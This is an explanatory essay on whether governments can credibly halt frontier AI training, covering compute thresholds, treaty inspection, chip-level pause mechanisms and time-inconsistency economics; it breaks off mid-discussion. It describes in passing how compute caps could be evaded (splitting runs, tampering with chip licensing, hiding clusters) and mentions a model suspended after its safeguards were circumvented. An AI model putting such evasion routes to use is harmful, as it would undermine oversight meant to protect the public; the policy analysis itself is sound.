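# Whether a government can credibly halt frontier AI training, and what laboratories gain from an announced cutoff date

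## What a pause, a cutoff date and a credible commitment are

Frontier training is the computation that produces an AI model more capable than any existing one. It is done by a few companies, which people in the field call laboratories, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. It requires large amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them.

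Proposals to stop frontier training go back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month halt. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an argument for limits on AI progress, within hours of each other.

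An announcement that training will stop is a promise about future conduct. Whether a government could make such a promise believable, and whether a laboratory that makes or backs one is accepting a limit or seeking an advantage, depend largely on exactly what the promise would stop, when the halt would begin and when it would end.

### How a laboratory makes a model, and where a halt could apply

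A laboratory starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data. Each error leads to a small change in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the longest and most expensive stage, and the one that gives the model its basic abilities.

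Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program. A scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A laboratory can run more reinforcement learning on a model it has already pretrained, so if a rule stopped only pretraining, laboratories could still build more capable models.

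Employees then use the model inside the company, often before any customer sees it. They use it to write code and run experiments, including experiments that help build the next model. Using AI models to build their more capable successors is called recursive self-improvement. Finally, the company releases the model by selling access to it or by publishing the weights so that anyone can run it.

A halt could apply at any of these points, and in 2026 the laboratories tried this at several of them. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future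 models more capable.

Halting training prevents a model from being made, while halting release only keeps the public from misusing it. The company's researchers can still use an unreleased model, a thief can steal its weights, and the company can put it on sale at short notice. Company policies have treated the two kinds of halt separately for years. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes OpenAI's safety framework of the time, which graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, but it could continue developing a model that scored high, including by training it further.

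The AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, has tried to estimate how much it matters where in the development process a delay is applied. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, applying the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A six-week delay to one pretraining run, with other research continuing, would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These estimates come from one group's model and are not quite comparable, since the 14-day wait recurs with every new model and the six-week delay happens once. Both Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario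 Amodei, accept that researchers who keep their chips and their best existing models continue to make progress while the large run waits, but Amodei is more optimistic about the delay. UA.News reports him as conceding that this smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all.

Anyone who announces a halt must also say which training it covers. The Sanders bill defines this by compute. Its House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that a new federal official would adjust each year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An inspector can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they run, but as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models. OpenAI prefers to measure the model itself, chiefly by perplexity, a score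 for how well it predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

### Pauses, cutoff dates, pacing and conditional promises

News coverage often runs together four kinds of announcement that commit their makers to quite different things.

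A pause is a halt to frontier training that is meant to end, either after a set time or when some condition holds. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Hahn objects in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that the report left all three open, and that without conditions for resuming, a pause only defers the problem. The Sanders bill does set such conditions, since its pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. The length of the pause would therefore depend on budgets and appointments as much as on safety. Congress could prolong it by underfunding the department, and the president could shorten it by hiring quickly.

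A cutoff date is a date, announced in advance, after which frontier training, or training above a set limit, must stop. It sets when the halt begins but not whether it ends, so it could start either a pause or a permanent ban. Its distinguishing feature is the interval between the announcement and the cutoff, during which firms can prepare, lobby or rush their training, and governments can change their minds.

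Pacing slows frontier training by rule without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says explicitly that he does not mean "halting model training or technical progress". His later proposal for a law includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a laboratory may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing more broadly, as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction, which would include a pause. The narrower sense is more useful here because a laboratory can support pacing and oppose a pause without contradicting itself, as Amodei does.

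A conditional promise has the form "if the model can do X, we stop". The Carnegie Endowment's primer calls these if-then commitments. In its example, a developer whose model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to make sure that users could not extract such help and that terrorists could not steal the weights. A developer unable to do both should neither deploy nor even store the model, which in practice probably means stopping further development once the warning signs appear. People who disagree about how soon such abilities will arrive can still agree on this kind of promise, because developers give up little if the abilities never arrive. Testing for these abilities is difficult because a model that seems harmless in an evaluation may prove dangerous when someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools, so the primer suggests acting while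 the model is still some distance from the threshold.

Some conditional promises specify no test for when they apply. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI likewise would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Both statements may be sincere, but each depends on the company's own judgement, and an outsider cannot tell whether its condition has been met.

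### Who makes the promise

The same words carry different weight from a government, from one laboratory and from several laboratories acting together.

A government can bind every laboratory on its territory, including those that object, and can punish violations. The House bill sets fines and up to 20 years in prison for individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions. But a later legislature can repeal the law, and a national law does not by itself stop a laboratory in another country.

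A single laboratory can pause training immediately without asking anyone. The pause binds only that laboratory, which can reverse it just as quickly, and its rivals keep training in the meantime.

If several laboratories slowed down together, each could avoid the penalty for slowing down alone, provided that each could check on the others. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break competition law. Amodei describes some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and in need of government support. He and OpenAI disagree about how far to rely on coordination between laboratories. Amodei wants legislation, including a power for the government to block internal training as well as releases. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose shared industry standards. Diario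 TI points out that they don't say who would verify compliance or what the consequence of a breach would be.

### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because its maker will be able and willing to keep it when the time comes. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat is a commitment to hurt someone if they do a certain thing, and a promise is a commitment to do your part if they do theirs. In both cases the speaker may prefer not to follow through when the moment arrives, and the listener knows it. If the listener complies, however, only the promise has to be carried out.

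In Schelling's example, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve wants to free his captive but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive promises to keep silent and may well mean it, but once he is free he will have every reason to talk. Schelling's remedy is for the captive to give the kidnapper evidence of something shameful he has done, so that talking would ruin him too. The kidnapper can then release him because the captive no longer has the option of talking safely. Schelling saw the legal "right" to be sued in the same way, since people can trust a company's contracts if they can take it to court.

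A government that announces a halt threatens laboratories with penalties if they train after the date, and promises those that comply that it will not let a competitor keep training. A laboratory's own pledge is nearly all promise, and Schelling would ask what the laboratory has handed over to guarantee it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this tradition to a different promise, that the United States would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. They distinguish measures that penalize breaking the promise, such as a public vow that would embarrass a leader who abandoned it, from measures that make breaking it difficult or impossible. They also identify two weaknesses that seem to apply to a training halt. The gains from breaking the promise may grow to exceed even a penalty that first looked severe, and the people who made the promise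 may leave office or change their minds before they have to keep it.

Patell and Guest also rely on costly signals, which are acts that show intent because an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating them. Their example is a country that mobilises its troops in a crisis. For a laboratory, giving up months of sales from a finished model would be stronger evidence of intent than an essay about caution.

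Time inconsistency arises when the best policy to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out when its date arrives. For example, a teacher announces a final exam so that students will study. By the morning of the exam they have studied, and everyone would be happier to cancel it, including the teacher, who would otherwise have to mark it. Students who expect this don't study. A government that sets a halt for a future year may face the same incentive to cancel when that year arrives.

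Front-loading means doing an activity earlier to finish it before a ban begins. A laboratory that expected a cutoff in two years, for example, might start its largest training runs now. Grandfathering exempts what already exists when a rule takes effect. The Sanders bill appears to do this, since The Standard describes its bar on deployment as covering unreleased systems, which would leave released ones on the market. Regulatory capture means shaping a rule or regulator to serve the firms it should restrain. Amodei notes that Anthropic's calls for regulation have drawn accusations of regulatory capture.

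### Whether anyone has set a date

No government or laboratory appears to have set a calendar date for ending frontier training. News searches on 4 December 2026 found none, but they covered only that autumn and could have missed an earlier, little-noticed announcement.

The dates in the news are not cutoff dates for AI training. Anthropic's January date is when a training run is due to start. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has set a deadline for an agreement, since he wants countries to agree an AI safety compact at the G20 summit of 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Sanders bill comes closest to a government halt, but it is not law, and its pause would end when a condition is met. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie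 Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump rejects calls for a slowdown and treats leadership in AI as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

So there is no direct evidence on how a dated halt to frontier training would fare. What there is comes from dated bans in other industries and from the laboratories' own undated pauses, and people who look at it reach four different views:

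- A government, or several together, could stop frontier training and keep it stopped, because training needs huge numbers of chips from a supply chain with very few suppliers, as the researchers behind Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* argue.
- An announced halt would not hold, because whoever kept going while the others stopped could inherit the lead, and everyone knows this in advance.
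- The laboratories' leaders say that they would accept limits which bound all of them, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not.
- Critics such as the author of Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* suspect that a laboratory gains from announcing a delay that outsiders cannot check and that it can end whenever it declares itself satisfied.

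## The case that a government can stop frontier training

People who think a halt is enforceable argue mainly that a government would be able to keep its promise, and say less about whether it would be willing to. Frontier training depends on scarce chips in large data centres that use a lot of power, so a government that wanted to stop it would know which sites to check.

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the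 nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the technology for a "Compute Pause Button". Joep Meindertsma, who co-wrote it, belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international pause. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 brought the idea of a pause to a wide public.

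### The 2023 letter

The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked every laboratory to immediately stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, to allow time for what Hahn calls safety guardrails. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

No laboratory stopped, and governments asked for information rather than imposing a moratorium. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order with reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that the model's maker must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.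 Neither measure prevented anyone from training a model. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ operations, and by 2025 about 30 models had done so, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

This is poor evidence on whether a halt can be enforced, because nobody tried to enforce one. The letter relied on laboratories to halt voluntarily and did not explain how a government would make them comply. The later proposals are attempts to explain how.

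### From the chip factory to the power switch

The MIRI treaty would begin with the United States and China. It would ban using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Any other run above 10²² would need permission. These limits are low enough that the treaty would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The Sanders bill's threshold is ten times higher than the treaty's ban.

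Software is easy to copy and hide, so the treaty relies on controlling hardware, starting with the factories. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Governments already exploit this concentration. The United States began restricting sales of AI chips and design tools to Chinese buyers in 2022. Export controls determine who may buy chips, but no international body tracks every chip after it leaves the factory. Under the treaty, inspectors would follow each AI chip from production to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add production quotas, like those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets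 each year for controlled drugs. The main weakness is that China is developing its own supply chain, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

A government would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues count these in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The largest data centres of 2025 held the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s and are hard to hide. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the buildings and their electrical substations. Intelligence services could probably also find a site with 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

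The treaty would require governments to register every cluster of more than 16 chips. They would have 120 days to find these clusters and list the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. They would also have to update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their property, but a university with a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored site and use it remotely. No international register of this kind exists. The closest American measure that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite is a proposed rule that would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

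A laboratory would have to report any run above 10²² operations before starting it, and hand over its code, data and an estimate of the compute. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. European law imposes duties on the makers of large models but doesn't require a permit to train one.

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip line because a cluster that small would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 chips would reach it in under three hours, so occasional visits would be of little use at a large site. The treaty instead provides for continuous checks, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. The International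 Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial power plant. Such a system is still only a proposal for AI data centres.

These inspectors would also have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than inference did, so a rule that allowed only slow cables could prevent training while permitting inference. But Al Ramiah and colleagues report that researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models, with comparable results, across connections about a hundred times slower than training previously needed, so such a rule may not work for much longer.

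If the inspectors could not establish what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. The treaty would authorise cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres as a last resort. Governments have already used sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against nuclear programmes, and they can physically cut off a building's electricity whether or not the law allows it. No government appears to have used any of these means to stop a training run.

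Hahn argues that the nuclear precedent counts against a pause, because arms control "succeeded not by pausing physics research but by managing deployment". This is only partly right. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, which hindered the development of larger warheads as well as their use. Hahn also observes that the inspection systems took decades to build, which is harder to answer. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher claims only that governments have done similar things before "to some extent", and he warns his audience not to conclude that the proposed treaty would be normal or easy.

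### A pause button inside the chip

Inspection on this scale is expensive, and few governments would welcome foreign inspectors in their data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want the chips themselves to enforce the limit. The simplest example is offline licensing, in which a chip's built-in software would count down a budget of operations. Once the budget ran out, the chip would stop, or slow drastically, until an authority issued a new licence. The authority could pause training by withholding new licences, even if the chips had no internet connection. Intel already sells processor features that it can activate remotely, though for commercial reasons.

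Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this with three other mechanisms. The development times are estimates that they take from earlier research.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Estimated development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Stop or slow a chip when its licensed operations run out | Within a year, using a software update | Owners could tamper with the software or forge licences |
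| Fixed sets | Limit how many chips can work together, or how fast they exchange data | Less than a year | Newer methods can spread training across separate clusters |
| Tamper-proof compute caps | Use a sealed second processor to count operations and halt the chip | Several years | A developer could split one large run into many small ones |
| Model locking | Encrypt a model's weights so that nobody can release it without approval | One to five years | The developer could still misuse the model internally |

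The mechanisms that could be ready soonest are also the easiest to defeat. Scher and colleagues expect that chips able to resist a determined government will take another two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after researchers first made that estimate. A government that announced a halt for next year would have to rely on inspectors and switch off whatever they could not check.

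### Whether limiting compute limits capability

All these measures restrict compute, which only indirectly indicates what a model can do. Caputo objects that existing rules assume AI improves mainly through larger pretraining runs, although laboratories have found other ways to improve it. A "reasoning" model, for example, gives better answers by using extra compute during inference, when it works through a user's question at length. A limit on training does not count that compute.

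In early 2025 Caputo also saw signs that pretraining was reaching its limits because good text was running short. Laboratories still plan large pretraining runs, but his objection does not depend on those runs ending.

The MIRI treaty covers reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining alone would miss, because it defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights. Its limit of 10²³ operations on further training would prevent a laboratory from greatly improving a model it already had.

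The treaty's limits could also fall over time. The head of its technical body could lower a limit immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that regulators lower the limit once a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than its predecessors needed.

Another reply is to regulate capability directly. The EU's AI Act already does this in part, since the European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on what it can do. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. A government can use a capability test to stop a laboratory from releasing a model or training it further, but the test comes too late if the halt is meant to prevent that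 model from existing.

Better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute, are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match a 10²⁶ run today in a little over four years. The 16-chip line would have to fall at the same rate, to less than a single H100 within three years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

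Progress may be much faster than that. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, where "catch-up" means matching a capability already achieved. If the 60× figure is right and the trend holds, the four years shrink to less than fourteen months. The two estimates are so far apart that regulators could not know in advance how quickly to lower a threshold.

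This is why the treaty would also restrict research. Governments would ban work on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but would permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but without the restriction their limits on compute would gradually stop working.

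Inference is now probably the weakest part of the plan. The treaty would let companies keep running existing models, partly because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to advance superintelligence. Laboratories now use their models to help build the next generation. Scher and colleagues foresaw this difficulty, writing that once a model can automate much of AI research, a halt must control what existing models do as well as which new ones laboratories train, which requires more intrusive monitoring. When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the proposal in conference proceedings in July, they still believed it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that further advances could weaken it. The claim that it would be sufficient is harder to defend for current models than for those of 2025.

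### When the halt would begin and end

Because inference is so hard to police, people in this camp want governments to prepare for a halt before anyone agrees that one is necessary. MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction* calls this preparation an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI worldwide, with the "Halt" to come later. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise do not assume that governments are ready to pause, and want the pause button built first.

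Scher and colleagues also want the conditions for starting a halt written down in advance. They favour numerical limits because a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations per training run is unambiguous, while countries can argue indefinitely over whether a model is "dangerous". They set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

Conditions for ending the halt are harder to write, and calls for a pause often lack them. Hahn complained, among other things, that Anthropic's June report did not establish how well researchers would need to understand the inside of a model before training could resume. The 2023 letter set a minimum pause of six months, but that time could pass without anyone solving the problem. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence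 until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely. The passage gives conditions for ending the ban but does not define consensus or buy-in.

Under the MIRI proposal, training might resume once research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that its methods worked. Scher and colleagues also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. They leave the exact tests to negotiators and think meeting these conditions might take decades. Until then the halt would continue by default, because the United States and China would both have to agree to loosen the treaty.

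The withdrawal rules are meant to make this commitment hold. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to hand over its larger chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Like Schelling's captive, it would have given up what it needed to profit from breaking its word. The drafters admit that this might fail against a government that refused to comply, and they cite North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

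Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, and they list the drawbacks for a government, including lost benefits from AI, losses to industry and the end of the American lead. MIRI replies that a lack of political will is "often true of many policies right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or near miss could change minds quickly. In the meantime, it proposes that the United States and China first track their own chips, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. A gradual approach is easier to agree on and gives inspectors time to learn. But Scher and colleagues recognise that if governments registered the largest data centres first, states might hide chips and build secret sites before the smaller ones had to be registered.

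## The case that an announced halt would not hold

Inspectors and licensed chips would give a government the means to stop frontier training, but it would still have to be willing to use them when the date arrived. By then companies would have built more data centres, and the officials who announced the date might have left office. Sceptics expect the government to back out and the laboratories to anticipate this and prepare to keep training.

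The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) worked out the general argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there, and people who believed this would stay away. But builders know that the government will protect the houses once enough are standing, so they build anyway and the government ends up paying for the dams.

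The formal version of the argument has two periods. People make a decision in the first, such as whether to build, and the government chooses its policy in the second. The best plan accounts for how the expected policy affects the first decision. By the second period people have already made that decision, so a government that does what is best at that point ignores the effect. The two approaches give the same policy only if people's decisions do not depend on the policy they expect, or if changes in those decisions make no difference to society. Neither is true of a training halt, because laboratories plan data centres years ahead, and the more they build, the more a halt costs.

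Better leaders or broader agreement would not remove the problem. The argument does not assume a short-sighted or corrupt government, and Kydland and Prescott say that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *“Rules vs. Discretion” After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

A promise to halt frontier AI training may be harder to keep than a promise to honour patents. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, yet governments honour patents because they want more inventions, and Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously propose otherwise. Governments grant patents all the time, so breaking one promise would discourage the next inventor, and patent holders can sue. A halt might happen only once, and the companies it bound might be the ones asking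 the government to cancel it.

### A model of the decision

Letting training continue would bring a government benefits including jobs, tax revenue, higher share prices and military advantage. On the cutoff date, it would keep its word only if those benefits were smaller than the harm it expects to avoid by stopping training plus the damage from breaking its word, such as lost trust, lawsuits and angry voters.

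Suppose, using invented numbers, that H is 7 and R is 2, for a total of 9. If the laboratories believe in the date, they invest less in data centres they might not be able to use, so B is 8, below the total, and the government keeps the date. If they do not believe in it, they build more data centres. A halt would then leave more capital idle and put more jobs at risk, so B is 11 and the government drops the date. The laboratories are right in both cases, although the government's priorities are the same.

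The result also depends on R:

| Cost of breaking its word (R) | H + R | If laboratories believe the date (B = 8) | If they do not (B = 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | Government drops it | Government drops it |
| 2 | 9 | Government keeps it | Government drops it |
| 5 | 12 | Government keeps it | Government keeps it |

With these numbers, the outcome depends on what the laboratories believe whenever R is between 1 and 4. If R is 2 and B falls steadily from 11 to 8 as the laboratories become more confident in the date, the government keeps the date once they think it has more than a two-thirds chance of holding. But no laboratory controls B alone. A laboratory that took the date seriously but saw its rivals building anyway would have reason to expect a cancellation, and to start building too.

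The model's main weakness is that it holds H fixed. More data centres could also mean more dangerous models, and if the extra building raised H from 7 to 10, the total would be 12 and the government would keep the date even with B at 11. A serious accident could have the same effect. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone put H so high that no economic gain could outweigh it. For them, the danger is that the government in office on the date will not share their estimate. H could also fall for a good reason, such as a breakthrough in safety research. Cancelling the halt would then be sensible, but outsiders might struggle to tell it from a broken promise.

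Companies do not appear to be preparing for a halt. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts expect AI capital spending to stay strong in 2027. This suggests that a government announcing a date in 2027 would start with a high B. Because no government has announced a date, the forecast does not show that companies would disbelieve one.

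Waiting could also weaken a government's ability to enforce a halt. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways this could happen, including the spread of AI chips, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Barnett thinks governments may be unable to tell when they are about to pass a point of no return, so he too wants them to take relatively cheap steps now to prepare.

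### Ways for a government to bind itself

A government can try to increase R, or to remove its own ability to cancel. It can also try to keep B low.

Kydland and Prescott propose simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government breaks them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggest that Congress could legislate economic rules that take effect only after two years. A compute limit is simple enough, but a two-year delay would give laboratories time to build data centres and finish large training runs before the halt began. It would make more sense to start the halt quickly and apply the delay to any repeal.

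Even then, a later Congress could repeal the delay along with the halt. The repeal would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, so a statute is harder to undo than an executive order, which the next president can revoke alone. The exception for emergencies is another weakness, because a president could declare an emergency on the grounds that a rival country was pulling ahead.

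The American government has so far relied on discretion. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models three days after their public release, because someone had demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Garekar reports that the ban lasted a couple of weeks. An executive order signed a week before the suspension does not specify who may halt a deployment, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), and it states that it does not authorise mandatory approval before release. The episode shows that the government can act quickly against a released model, but it is weak evidence that the government would keep a long-standing promise to stop training, because officials had promised nothing in advance and could lift the ban when they liked.

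**An independent agency.** Many governments let an independent central bank set interest rates, partly because of a problem that Kydland and Prescott described. In their model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expect. This tempts a government to create surprise inflation, but people learn to expect it, and the country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* discusses similar problems in tax policy and bank regulation. For example, a government that has vowed never to rescue a failing bank may rescue one anyway because too many people depend on it.

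An independent AI agency could have a single task and a director with a fixed term, so it would probably give less weight to share prices than a president would. But it would have no record when it faced its first cutoff date, unlike a central bank, which people can judge by its many past decisions on interest rates. Legislators could also cut the agency's budget or abolish it. The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders bill would be less independent if it were an ordinary cabinet department, because its head would answer to the president.

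A law could start the halt automatically, without another vote, for instance when a model reached a set score on a test. Opponents would then need a majority to prevent the halt. Chips that require regular licence renewals would go further, since they would stop working if a divided government did nothing. However, whoever ran the test and certified the result would come under heavy pressure when the score was close to the limit, and the licensing authority could keep renewing the licences.

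Fines for laboratories that train after the date make cheating less attractive, but they do not bind the government, which can decline to collect them. To increase R, a penalty has to fall on the government itself. For example, the government could sign contracts in advance promising that, if it cancelled the halt, it would compensate laboratories that had cut their investment. This would also make it safer for a laboratory to believe the promise. In the invented example, R would have to rise from 2 to more than 4. If B then grew to 13, even an R of 5 would not be enough. Patell and Guest identified this weakness in penalties generally. Voters might also object to paying AI companies because the government had allowed them to keep training.

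**Treaty obligations.** If one country broke a treaty, the others could retaliate, which would raise R. A treaty could also lower B, because a country gives up less by stopping if its rivals stop too. The withdrawal rules in the MIRI draft would lower B further. But companies would keep building while a treaty was being negotiated, and governments do leave treaties. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

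**Limits on building.** Kydland and Prescott mention a law against building houses on the flood plain. The equivalent for AI would be to restrict new data centres before the cutoff date, so that B never reached 11. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that restricting energy investment to limit AI is politically infeasible, because data centres and power plants have many other uses.

The November 2026 elections make that claim less certain. Voters approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton. Texas, a major site for data centres, elected Gina Hinojosa as governor after she called for a pause on new projects until the state adopted tougher rules. Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026) attributes local opposition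 largely to electricity costs and water use, so these were not votes against frontier training. Newton also warns that laboratories can build in other states or countries. Still, restrictions on construction would lower B whatever the voters' motives. They also take effect before the cutoff date, so they do not depend on the government remaining willing to carry out the halt.

### A pause also promises an end

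A government that announces a pause, unlike one that announces a permanent ban, promises both that training will stop and that it will resume. Laboratories that doubted training would resume might fight the pause as hard as they would fight a ban, or move abroad. Those that expected it to resume would have a reason to keep buying chips while they waited. This would increase the pressure to end the pause early, and the laboratories would then resume training with far more compute than before.

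Neither a fixed end date nor a safety condition alone guarantees both safety and a limited delay, so a government might be tempted to promise both. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates when a government cannot keep both promises.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its compute between serving customers, making its AI systems more capable and making them safer. The modeled period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It lasts 18 months at full speed.

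The government promises to cap the monthly risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI, which in Gan's scenario is about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, with the 12 months representing the time a rival would need to catch up. The laboratory therefore has at most 30 months, which is the 18 it would need at full speed plus the 12-month delay.

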